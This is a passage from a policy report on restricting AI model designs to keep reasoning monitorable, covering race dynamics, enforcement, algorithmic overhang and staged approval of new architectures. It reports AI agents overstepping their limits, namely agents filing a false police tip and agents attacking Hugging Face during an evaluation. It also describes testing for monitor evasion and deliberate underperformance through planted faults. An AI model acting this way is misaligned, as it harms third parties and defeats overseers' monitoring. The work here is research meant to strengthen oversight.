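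When this risk is low, the firms always race. When it is high, only restraint is stable. In between, either can happen. Starting level with safety, both firms do better by keeping pace with it than by racing if

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as the actual risk does. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If racing together would raise both firms' profits by about 10% a year, and developing safely means going at half the maximum speed, both firms gain from restraint once the effective hazard exceeds 5% a year. Even then, one firm might gain more by racing while the other held back.

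Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms keep new capabilities secret for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. They conclude that transparency about internal models matters. This is compatible with the earlier finding that information is dangerous, because the two findings concern different uses of information. A firm has more reason to skimp on safety if it learns that its rival is close behind, but less reason to break an agreement if it can see that its rival is keeping it. Inspectors should therefore report promptly whether each company has followed the design rule, and reveal as little as possible about how capable its unreleased models are.

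### How close the developers are

The leading American companies are close enough for small delays to matter. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that they are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He called the company's six-week postponement of its next pre-training run "very substantial" in such a race. Six weeks is about 1.4 months, close to the lower estimate of the delay a design rule would cause each year. A day before his announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, so at least one rival was publicising gains from the process Amodei wanted to slow.

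Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for the delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that the newly listed company's shares were up 8%, but doesn't show that the delay caused the rise. Developers face more direct commercial pressure over how they design models. An opinion column in Mint argues that models that reveal less of their reasoning could be more powerful and cheaper to run, and that OpenAI started a more dangerous race by pursuing this advantage with Astra.

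Chinese companies are further behind, but not by much. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Amodei estimates six to 12 months, according to NTN24's *Anthropic frena seis semanas el desarrollo de sus nuevos modelos de IA*. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and measures against copying take effect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch AI's average of about seven months and adds two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for months before release.

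Other reports make the race look closer. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) says that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, almost matched Anthropic's most advanced model. Both accounts could be true even with a lag of six or seven months, since two models can score similarly even if one company reached that level half a year earlier.

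Most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, so their lag behind American companies is roughly how long it takes before anyone can download a model as capable as the best American ones. An American design rule therefore couldn't stop people from getting models about as capable as today's leading ones within a year or so, unless the Chinese companies slowed down too.

### Withdrawal, violation and reinterpretation

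Inspections mainly deter developers from breaking the rule in secret, but a developer could also abandon it openly. Detection is then certain, but the company still benefits from withdrawing if it gains more from the new design than it loses in reputation and contracts. If the gain, b, is 1.5 months and the damage to its reputation is equivalent to one month, even perfect inspections won't stop the company from withdrawing.

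A developer could also keep the rule's wording but gradually change its meaning. It might call a new kind of memory "scaffolding", or call a looped model a "transformer". People may then disagree about whether a design is allowed, even if they can all see it. In that case, the p in the formula is the chance that someone with authority calls the design a breach.

In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In November, though no longer bound by the old pledge, it delayed its next model anyway. A company may therefore be willing to slow down at a time of its own choosing even if it won't promise to do so in advance.

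OpenAI's conduct is closer to reinterpretation. No agreed rule prohibited Astra's looped layers. But OpenAI compared the model's depth only with an unpublished figure, did not define its limit on further loss of monitoring, and gave outside assessors narrower terms than its chief executive had promised.

So far there are public examples of developers withdrawing from commitments or reinterpreting them, but no confirmed case of one secretly breaking a promise about model designs. This is only weak evidence that secret cheating is rare, because outsiders have hardly been able to check. Still, a rule-maker should plan for the failures that have already happened. An independent body could rule on disputed designs before training starts. The rule could also require six months' notice of withdrawal, keeping the old limits in force while other companies decide how to respond.

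### What could hold a developer to the rule

Several kinds of pressure are available, and they reach different parties.

| Means | Who could enforce it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Public commitment | Customers, investors and staff; courts if the company misled people | The company that made it |
| Liability | People harmed by a model, through the courts | An identifiable developer or user that can pay |
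| Licensing | A federal agency to which Congress has given the power | Companies that train or release models in the United States |
| Competition law | Federal and state authorities, and private plaintiffs | Companies that agree on limits with each other |
| White House accord | Nobody, in law | Its six corporate signatories, by political pressure |
| US–China talks | Each government, by withdrawing cooperation or retaliating | The other government |

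Public commitments are the quickest option to adopt. They can make secretly breaking the rule riskier, because investors may sue a listed company that makes false statements about its designs. But the company can usually avoid that risk by announcing that it is dropping the commitment.

Liability could make a forbidden design unprofitable even if inspectors never found it. Suppose the design adds an expected D months' worth of damages, because the model is more likely to cause harm that its monitors miss. Cheating then pays only when

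p < (b − D)/(b + L)

With b = 1.5, L = 6 and D = 0.5, the threshold falls from 20% to 13%. If D is 1.5 or more, cheating brings no net gain at any chance of detection.

*Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that developers should not make models more capable by making them harder to scrutinize. It cites a series of incidents in 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. Victims usually have to prove that the developer was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. This is harder if the model left no readable record of why it acted. Courts or legislators could shift that burden to the developer by presuming negligence when it chose a design that left no such record. This would give companies a reason to keep written reasoning without banning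 any architecture.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, goes further and proposes strict liability, the standard American courts use for activities such as blasting with dynamite. The developer would pay for any harm, however careful it had been, so judges would not have to decide what careful AI research looks like. The company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for the full amount. Since developers would be liable whether or not their models' reasoning was readable, strict liability would discourage hidden reasoning only if such reasoning led to more harm or larger payments.

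Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also thinks liability could restrain developers, but only after changes to the law. Liability has practical limits too, because a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay and courts act only after the harm. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal to treat AI systems like animals in medieval English law, where dangerous dogs had owners who could be held responsible and foxes had none. Openly available models that thousands of developers copy and modify are like the foxes, because victims may find nobody to sue.

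Licensing would take effect before harm occurs. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine an American system in which companies would need government approval to train or release a model, much as aircraft makers need approval for a design. They think courts would probably allow such a system. But Congress would have to pass a law, because courts expect it to clearly authorize an agency to decide questions this important. The usual procedures for writing agency rules might also be too slow for AI.

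The Constitution matters more for a design rule than for a limit on computing power. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. In a 1996 case, an academic named Bernstein challenged a law that required a licence for his encryption program, and a federal district court agreed that software could be protected speech. The ruling does not bind other courts, and judges have since considered how much a program expresses ideas and how much it simply performs a task.

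A rule against publishing research on new architectures would be the most likely to be struck down. Courts presume that such advance restrictions on speech are unconstitutional, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A law would be more likely to survive if it restricted which models companies may train at scale or use, and left researchers free to describe any design. Even then, a company might argue that an approved list restricts its algorithms.

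Competition law could work against the rule. If the leading companies agreed to avoid a cheaper design, they would be agreeing not to compete on it, and the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If they argued that they were protecting the public, their defence would resemble one that the Supreme Court rejected in 1978, when the National Society of Professional Engineers claimed that its ban on competitive bidding prevented unsafe structures. A joint promise to publish monitorability results would carry less legal risk than a joint promise not to build something. Companies could also make separate commitments, although these would give each of them less assurance about the others. A law that imposed the limit on everyone would avoid the antitrust problem.

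The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws because it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The auditors could be useful if companies asked them to check designs, but a company that refused to do so would break no law.

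Enforcement between states depends on what each can do to the other. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that Washington and Beijing had agreed in September on talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits AI designs. According to El Financiero, neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to slow development. The talks could still help the two sides agree on definitions, which they would need before either could accuse the other of a breach.

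### Giving up the lead or protecting the leaders

Critics object that restricting a few American companies would give China the lead. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". On this view, losing 1.5 months a year is a large concession to a country that may not make the same sacrifice.

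If the lead is seven months and Chinese progress is unaffected, such a loss would use up the lead in almost five years. On the pessimistic estimate of 4.4 months lost per year, it would take about 19 months. The lead could disappear at once if American companies gave up a design as good as the transformer and Chinese companies adopted it. The objection is therefore weak for ordinary refinements but much more serious for a rare, large improvement.

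Even the first two figures may be too pessimistic, because Chinese companies rely on American progress. American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that Chinese companies recover half of that lead through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. Chinese companies also use methods that American companies have already proved, and they buy training tasks more cheaply once the tasks are a few months old. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on computing power or automated research would erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

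The evidence behind this reply is thin, as its author partly acknowledges, and estimates of the gain from distillation vary widely. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow and leave more room for a design rule. But outsiders can still see many of the actions a model takes when it writes software, and they can train on those. Copying also offers little protection in the case that should worry rule-makers most, where a Chinese company finds a much better architecture and no longer needs to follow American companies.

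Companies would lose customers as well as time if the rule made their models more expensive. El Financiero describes a test in which building the same website cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3. Polsia, an American startup, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Some customers already choose on price, and a rule that forced models to write longer chains of thought would give them another reason to switch. ChinaTalk argues, however, that revenue lost by American companies would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

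The other objection is that the rule would protect the leading companies. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. An approved list is especially open to this criticism because the incumbents' transformers would be on it from the start, while a newcomer with little computing power may have nothing to offer except a better architecture. If testing a new design cost $20 million, it would be a small expense for a company spending billions but perhaps a startup's whole budget. Incumbents would also supply many of the experts who decide what counts as safe.

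A rule-maker could reduce this advantage by exempting models well below the frontier, so that a startup could develop and sell a new design until its models approached the frontier. A public body could pay for the tests and publish the results, and any company could use a design once it was approved. A limit on opaque serial depth would favour incumbents less than a list of approved designs, because any design below the limit would be allowed without an application. These measures would not fully remove the disadvantage for a startup whose unreadable design was ready to compete at the frontier, since the rule would keep it from doing so until safety tools worked on that design.

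## What happens when withheld designs are released

When a rule keeps a promising design out of use, the people who found it still know about it. Over time, such designs form an algorithmic overhang, a stock of known or easily found improvements that developers are not using but could adopt all at once. They might do so when the rule expires, a court strikes it down, someone breaks it, or someone steals a design and publishes it. One generation of models could then include several years of improvements and use much more hardware than companies had when they shelved the designs.

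Most writing about overhangs concerns hardware. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang by how much leading companies could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules let them, especially by using more computing power for training. A cap on training compute creates a hardware overhang because chips keep improving while the cap holds. A rule limiting companies to vetted designs creates little hardware overhang, since they can still use every new chip to train those designs.

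### Three years of shelved designs

Suppose better algorithms triple efficiency each year and new architectures supply 30% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, as in the earlier estimate for an ordinary year. Architecture alone then multiplies efficiency by 3^0.3 = 1.39 a year. If researchers keep finding these improvements but nobody may use them, the stock after three years is worth

1.39³ ≈ 2.7

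With compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute normally grows 15-fold, so the stock equals

ln 2.7 / ln 15 ≈ 0.37 years, or 4.4 months

of ordinary progress. This is the loss of about 1.5 months a year from the earlier estimate, recovered all at once. The release therefore puts the developer where it would have been without the rule, not ahead of that point. On the pessimistic estimate, with a sixfold yearly gain and 70% of it from architecture, the stock would be worth a factor of 43, or about 13 months.

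Automated research would make the stock of withheld designs grow faster. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on models that companies use only internally, compares a threefold yearly gain in efficiency with an accelerated ninefold gain. The table applies the same 30% share to both rates and to research at ten times the ordinary speed.

| Speed of algorithmic research | Withheld gain per year | Stock after three years | Equivalent at the ordinary pace of progress |
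|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.39× | 2.7× | 4.4 months |
| Twice as fast | 1.93× | 7.2× | 8.8 months |
| Ten times as fast | 27× | about 20,000× | 44 months |

The last row is probably too high, because researchers may run short of compute for experiments. Developers may also lack the compute to exploit such large gains. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them.

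That possibility could also make a release more abrupt. Compute would grow 125-fold during the three years, so a design that helped little when researchers found it might help a lot when the rule ended. Small tests during the restriction could therefore underestimate the jump, as with the transformer.

Engineering problems would slow the release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developers have to adapt a new algorithm to their hardware and existing software before they can use it at scale. Even a well-understood design needs a full training run, so a release "all at once" would still take months.

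### Designs that nobody has found yet

The immediate jump would be the full 4.4 months if researchers had already found every improvement and could use it right away. If the rule had also stopped the research, no improvements would be ready, so progress would resume at its old rate and the developer would stay 4.4 months behind where it would otherwise have been. AI Impacts thinks the developer would partly catch up, but doesn't know by how much. If half the gain on a logarithmic scale were ready, the immediate jump would be 2.2 months.

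A shelved design is also less useful than one developers have improved through use. Companies learn from each training run how to carry out the next. As AI Impacts notes, a run of 10^28 operations would go better if the company had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. Developers would lack this experience with a design they had tried only on small models.

Stopping research into new designs may only postpone the jump in capabilities if AI systems do the searching afterwards. At ten times the ordinary speed, they could make three years of missed discoveries in 3.6 months. They would also have better models and more compute than researchers had when the restriction began. Whether anyone has already found the designs therefore matters less in a period of fast automated research than it would today.

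### The argument that pauses cause jumps

In September 2023, during a debate about pausing AI development, Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would make sudden advances more likely. In Belrose's view, if each AI system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can use well-tested older systems to help align the new one. A large jump would leave them less time to notice and correct problems, and the older systems might be too weak to help.

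The essay assumes that governments would pause software but not hardware. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold in ten years, and ending the pause would make the whole increase available for training at once. Belrose thinks a gradual ending would help but could not fully solve this, because the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. Belrose also thinks a carefully planned ending is unlikely, since progress in countries outside the pause would create pressure to lift it quickly. Matthew Barnett adds in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a longer pause would cause a larger jump. On the ordinary estimate, ten years of withheld architectures would be worth a factor of 27, or about 15 months of progress.

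A participant in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* agreed that stopping temporarily and then removing all limits would make a sudden advance more likely, but denied that pause supporters were proposing this. AI Impacts similarly argues that rapid catch-up requires both that developers be able to catch up and that the limits end suddenly or fail.

Belrose's point about hardware barely applies to a design rule, because companies would already be using the new chips, but the point about correcting mistakes still holds. Safety researchers' experience with increasingly capable vetted models might not prepare them for a looped or latent-reasoning model that arrived with several years of improvements. Political pressure could also end a design rule abruptly, especially if a foreign company got good results from a forbidden architecture.

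### Have other technologies jumped after a ban?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external, such as a war or regulation, had stopped progress while an important input kept improving, and where progress then caught up rapidly. It found no good example.

Land speed records came closest to catching up after a pause. Progress largely stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Two years of rapid progress followed, but the records stalled again just short of their earlier trend. This resembles an algorithmic overhang more than a surplus of chips, because a better design existed for years before anyone used it to set a record. Few people put money into breaking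 speed records, though, so AI companies would probably adopt a useful design much sooner.

The LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* raised another possible example of overhang, the tonnage of the United States navy between the world wars. But the other great powers' navies did not follow the same pattern, and a navy's size depends more on the international situation than on technology.

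AI Impacts suggests several reasons overhangs are rare. Governments seldom remove restrictions completely. In 1975, for example, strict guidelines replaced a temporary ban on recombinant DNA experiments. Investors and skilled workers leave a restricted field, and demand for its inputs falls. A commenter at AI Impacts objected that AI might differ because its bottleneck may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

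These reasons apply only weakly to a design rule. AI companies would still grow, hire researchers and buy chips, and the rule would include a way to admit new designs. The historical record is therefore some evidence against a large jump after a ban on particular architectures, but weaker evidence than it is for a general ban on AI development.

How a rule ends may matter more than how long it lasts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set criteria for ending the whole agreement. A fixed expiry date would be easy to verify, but developers who expected a design rule not to be renewed could write the code and reserve the chips in the preceding months, then start training forbidden designs on the day the rule expired.

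### A growing incentive to cheat

The overhang makes the rule harder to enforce over time. In the first year, a company that secretly adopted every withheld architecture would gain about 1.5 months of progress. By the end of the third year, it could gain 4.4 months at once. With a six-month penalty, the chance of detection needed to deter the company therefore rises from 20% to 42%, so inspections that were good enough at the start could later be too weak.

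*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar effect in a model of a pause between two countries. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly broke the agreement. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because compute keeps growing. Both countries still gain from paying for enough monitoring until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved. These figures come from an illustrative scenario. A full pause also creates a surplus of compute that a design rule would not, but the gain from cheating grows with time under either policy.

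### What to do with research on excluded designs

The size of the overhang depends partly on what research the rule allows. The table's middle figure assumes that small experiments reveal half of the available gain, but nobody has measured the actual share.

| Research policy | Immediate jump after three years | What safety researchers can test | What a thief could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid it | Close to zero if everyone complies | Existing designs only | Little |
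| Allow it at small scale | About 2.2 months | Tools on small models | Ideas of uncertain value at full scale |
| Allow it in a few secured places | Up to 4.4 months | Tools on large models | Proven designs, and perhaps trained weights |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid much of this research, which suits its aim of halting progress towards superintelligence. But a research ban has a serious drawback for a rule that only restricts designs, because if a secret project found a powerful architecture, everyone else would have to deal with it without tested safety tools.

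Small-scale research lets safety teams prepare, but it spreads knowledge of the designs. A thief can steal an architecture by copying a few pages of text or code, whereas a model's weights can fill terabytes. If researchers publish their results, theft no longer matters, but every developer can start from the same designs when the rule ends.

A few secured laboratories could test promising designs at full scale, which is the best way to prepare for approving them. These laboratories would also have the best opportunity to cheat, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that outsiders may not notice improvements in models that a company uses only internally. Inspectors would therefore have to watch these laboratories more closely than other developers.

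Secrecy can't prevent independent discovery. Suppose five outside groups each have a 10% chance per year of finding a particular design. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it within three years is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%. Groups that use the same AI models may also tend to find the same designs, since copies of one model seemed to produce similar ideas in the automated search for linear attention.

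The best default is therefore to study withheld designs at small scale, and to run full-scale tests in secure facilities only on the few that look valuable enough for others to find and use. This approach leaves a larger immediate jump than a successful ban would, but safety researchers would know more about what was coming.

### When waiting is worth the jump

A large jump in capability is not necessarily more dangerous than the steady progress it replaces. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of using a model, which grows with time, from the danger of moving to a more capable one. In the paper's scenario, full-speed development has a 75% risk of catastrophe over 18 months. A 12-month pause at the start lowers this by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research makes no progress, because the developer has more compute after the pause and passes through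 the more dangerous levels of capability faster. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

The result depends on the danger of an advance being proportional to its speed. Gan accepts that if danger rises more steeply than speed, catching up quickly could add risk. To see how much this matters for shelved designs, suppose, as a simplification, that adopting one year's worth of new architectures today would create one unit of danger. Without the rule, developers adopt one such batch at the end of each year for three years, while with it they adopt all three batches at the end of the third year. Each year of safety work reduces the danger to some fraction of what it was, and the danger of the combined release grows in proportion to either its size or the square of its size.

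| Danger left after each year of safety work | Steady adoption | One release, danger proportional to size | One release, danger growing with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| 36% | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.42 |

If danger is proportional to size, waiting is better whenever safety work reduces the danger at all. If danger grows with the square of size, waiting is better only when each year of work leaves less than about 42% of the danger. The last row uses 36%, the share that remains after a year of ordinary safety research in Gan's scenario, but Gan fitted that figure to other forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured it.

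For a delay to make the eventual release safer, safety research has to cover the withheld designs. Three years spent improving chain-of-thought monitors would do little to make a sudden release of latent-reasoning models safer. A delay also does little good if research produces new designs faster than safety teams can test them. In either case, a sudden release is likely to be worse than steady adoption, which would have let researchers learn from each change before the next. Waiting is more likely to help when safety teams are testing their tools on the withheld designs and developers can adopt those designs gradually once the tools work.

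## Admitting new designs in stages

Under staged admission, developers first use a withheld design in small research models, and may use it at larger scale and with more freedom as the evidence improves. At each step, someone has to decide whether the safety tools work well enough on the design to allow the next. The approval points suggested earlier for AI-run research determine when a person has to make that decision, but the admission procedure must also specify what evidence is needed, who should judge it, and what sends a design back.

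### Five stages

| Stage | Evidence required | Who judges | What sends the design back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small research models | Opaque serial depth, error rates of refitted tools at several sizes, scores with and without written reasoning | The company's safety team | A tool loses what it relied on and nothing replaces it |
| Mid-size models with planted faults | Auditors find the faults about as often as in a vetted design | An outside assessor who plants the faults and keeps the answers | Auditors do worse, or the test is too small to tell |
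| Near-frontier model, for study only | Forecasts from smaller models hold, and monitors catch a model that testers have trained to evade them | The assessor and the company's head of safety, each with a veto | A missed forecast, or a disproportionate gain in unwritten reasoning |
| Limited internal use | Months of monitored work, with random checks of records that the monitor did not flag | A standards body or regulator | Serious misbehaviour that the monitor missed |
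| General use | The same tests again at fixed dates and after major changes | The same body | An expired or failed test |

A design that fails should go back to the stage where researchers can fix the problem, which may not be the previous one. For example, if a probe fails in the near-frontier model, researchers may need to return to small models to build a better probe.

The company can judge the first stage itself because small models pose little danger. Someone else should hold the answers used to judge later stages. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could judge the later stages, but its founders' own designs would be on the list from the start, which would give the founders some interest in slow reviews of everyone else's. Its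 reviewers would therefore need independent funding.

In the second stage, testers train faults into copies of a model. One copy might leave a security hole in code it writes for a particular customer, while another deliberately fails tests of dangerous knowledge. Auditors who don't know which copies are faulty then try to diagnose them. Redwood Research proposes auditing games of this kind and sets a high standard for a full diagnosis. The auditors should explain what the model does wrong, what motive or habit accounts for it, what triggers it, and what training caused it.

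Testers in the third stage give the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and see whether it can do both without a monitor detecting the harmful one. Redwood would begin by telling the model to avoid detection, then optimize the instructions, then fine-tune the model to succeed without being detected. At least some fine-tuning is necessary because a model might deliberately underperform during the test.

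### Testing capable models that the rule withholds

A tool that works on weak models may fail on strong ones, so reviewers need evidence from strong models of the new design. But the rule restricts those models, and if it banned all training of them, no new design could ever qualify.

The rule should therefore restrict what developers use a model for, and let them train a few near-frontier models only for study. These study models still carry some risk and need strong containment, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, not after a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research clusters with no live internet access, where teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out so that engineers can find gaps in the containment. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also cut off a research job's access to model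 output within 35 seconds of deciding to stop the job. If the cutoff system fails, it blocks every job. A study model should have at least these controls and should not work on its own successors.

Researchers can also learn more from each study model, and so need fewer, by comparing matched pairs. They train one model of the old design and one of the new to be equally capable. If the tools work less well on the new model, the design is the likely reason. Matching also limits the danger, because the new model need not be more capable than one already in use, although it may be better at hiding what it does.

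DiffusionGemma and the Gemma 4 model that Google DeepMind adapted it from are the closest published example of a matched pair, but some of the most useful parts of their comparison are missing. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* could not equalize the length of the two models' reasoning, because developers cannot set a thinking budget for either. It left out five tests in which at least one model reacted too little to the planted change, and a sixth because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, which would have left a monitor with nothing to detect. Testers could give the monitor something to detect by planting the same faults in both models.

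It is also unclear what "equally capable" should mean. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity, the measure OpenAI favours, is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The first problem mostly disappears when one company tests both models on the same text with the same code, but the second remains. It would be better to match the models on how well they do tasks when they can write out their reasoning, then compare what each can do without writing it out.

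Another remedy is to extrapolate from smaller models. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of sabotage attempts by a model with 1 billion parameters, 3% at 4 billion and 4.5% at 16 billion. If the miss rate grows by half with each fourfold increase in size, it will be about 15% at 1 trillion parameters. If it instead rises by a fixed amount with each fourfold increase, the best fit to the same results gives about 8%. Results from three small models cannot establish which forecast is right, and a tool may also fail abruptly, as Young's autoencoder did between 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. Assessors should therefore publish a forecast before each larger model is ready and check it afterwards. A run of accurate forecasts would be decent evidence that the next one will be accurate too. After a wrong forecast, the design would be sent back before anyone relied on it.

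In auditing games, testers know the right answers, which they usually don't with real misbehaviour, but the games have to be large. If auditors find 90% of the faults in the old design and 80% in the new, testers need about 200 faulty models of each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They can produce these by fine-tuning copies of one base model, though the copies then share its peculiarities. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Redwood would count a faulty model as realistic only if it is at least as hard to audit as current production models and behaves as if it had gone wrong for a plausible reason, such as training on tasks that reward cheating. It admits that this realism may be hard to combine with a known correct explanation.

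The study model is probably best used to combine these methods, by planting the same faults in a matched pair and comparing the results with forecasts from smaller pairs. Some faults might still appear only in models more capable than any vetted one, so approval should come with a limit on scale.

### OpenAI's safety cases

The nearest existing practice is *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September 2026. Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces them to safety-critical industries, which use them to justify deploying a system. OpenAI extends the idea to training, and wants structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because safety arguments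 are harder to make for AI models than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Some of its requirements could be used unchanged in an admission procedure. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, and that developers should set thresholds that block a run and track whether models recognise when they are being tested.

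*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of the review. Someone else on the team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the company should be able to trace all later uses of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models.

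By November, OpenAI was routinely applying the idea. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case. OpenAI has also used small runs to decide about a large one. When it paused its biggest training run in August, it tested behaviour and safeguards at smaller scale, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

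But the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and by the time that starts, OpenAI has already chosen the architecture and paid for pre-training. A reviewer who then found the architecture unreadable would have to reject a very expensive base model. An admission procedure would therefore also need a safety case before pre-training. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, although its board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee their decisions.

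Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a deeper problem with any such procedure by arguing that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing safety claims. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wrote the essay three days before OpenAI published its guidelines, so it isn't a reply to them. She says companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on the test.

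Cotra proposes that outside investigators spend less time checking companies' arguments and more time producing evidence. They would form hypotheses, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the data as possible. Competitors could then repeat the work on their own models, independent scientists could join the discussion, and everyone could judge whether the investigators were any good.

Her objection is strong against a certificate that a design is "safe", but weaker against narrow claims that an outsider can check, such as that auditors found 178 of 200 planted faults in a particular model. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI falls in between. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of the four claims Apollo will assess is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. To make that claim testable, Apollo has to specify which monitor would detect the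 reasoning, in which models and how often.

Someone still has to decide how many missed faults are acceptable, and no body of evidence yet links that number to the chance of a catastrophe. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which builds on Pachocki's proposal for common limits, acknowledges that interpreting shared standards will take some judgement. Reviewers should therefore treat the early admissions partly as experiments and the pass marks as provisional, and should publish the results for both admitted and rejected designs.

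### Certified bacteria and medical software

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists insert genes from one organism into another. The guidelines required stronger containment for riskier experiments. Physical containment ranged from P1 to P4. Biological containment meant using organisms that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory, and its levels for the usual host, the bacterium *E. coli* K-12, ranged from EK1 to EK3. To reach EK2, researchers had to show that the inserted DNA would survive in no more than one in 100 million bacteria under conditions meant to resemble those outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests in animals. Later that year the NIH certified χ1776, a deliberately weakened strain, as the first EK2 host.

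Evidence then accumulated that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared. Experts who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic strain. In later experiments, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus rarely infected mice. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and again in 1980, when it moved most K-12 experiments to the lowest level of containment.

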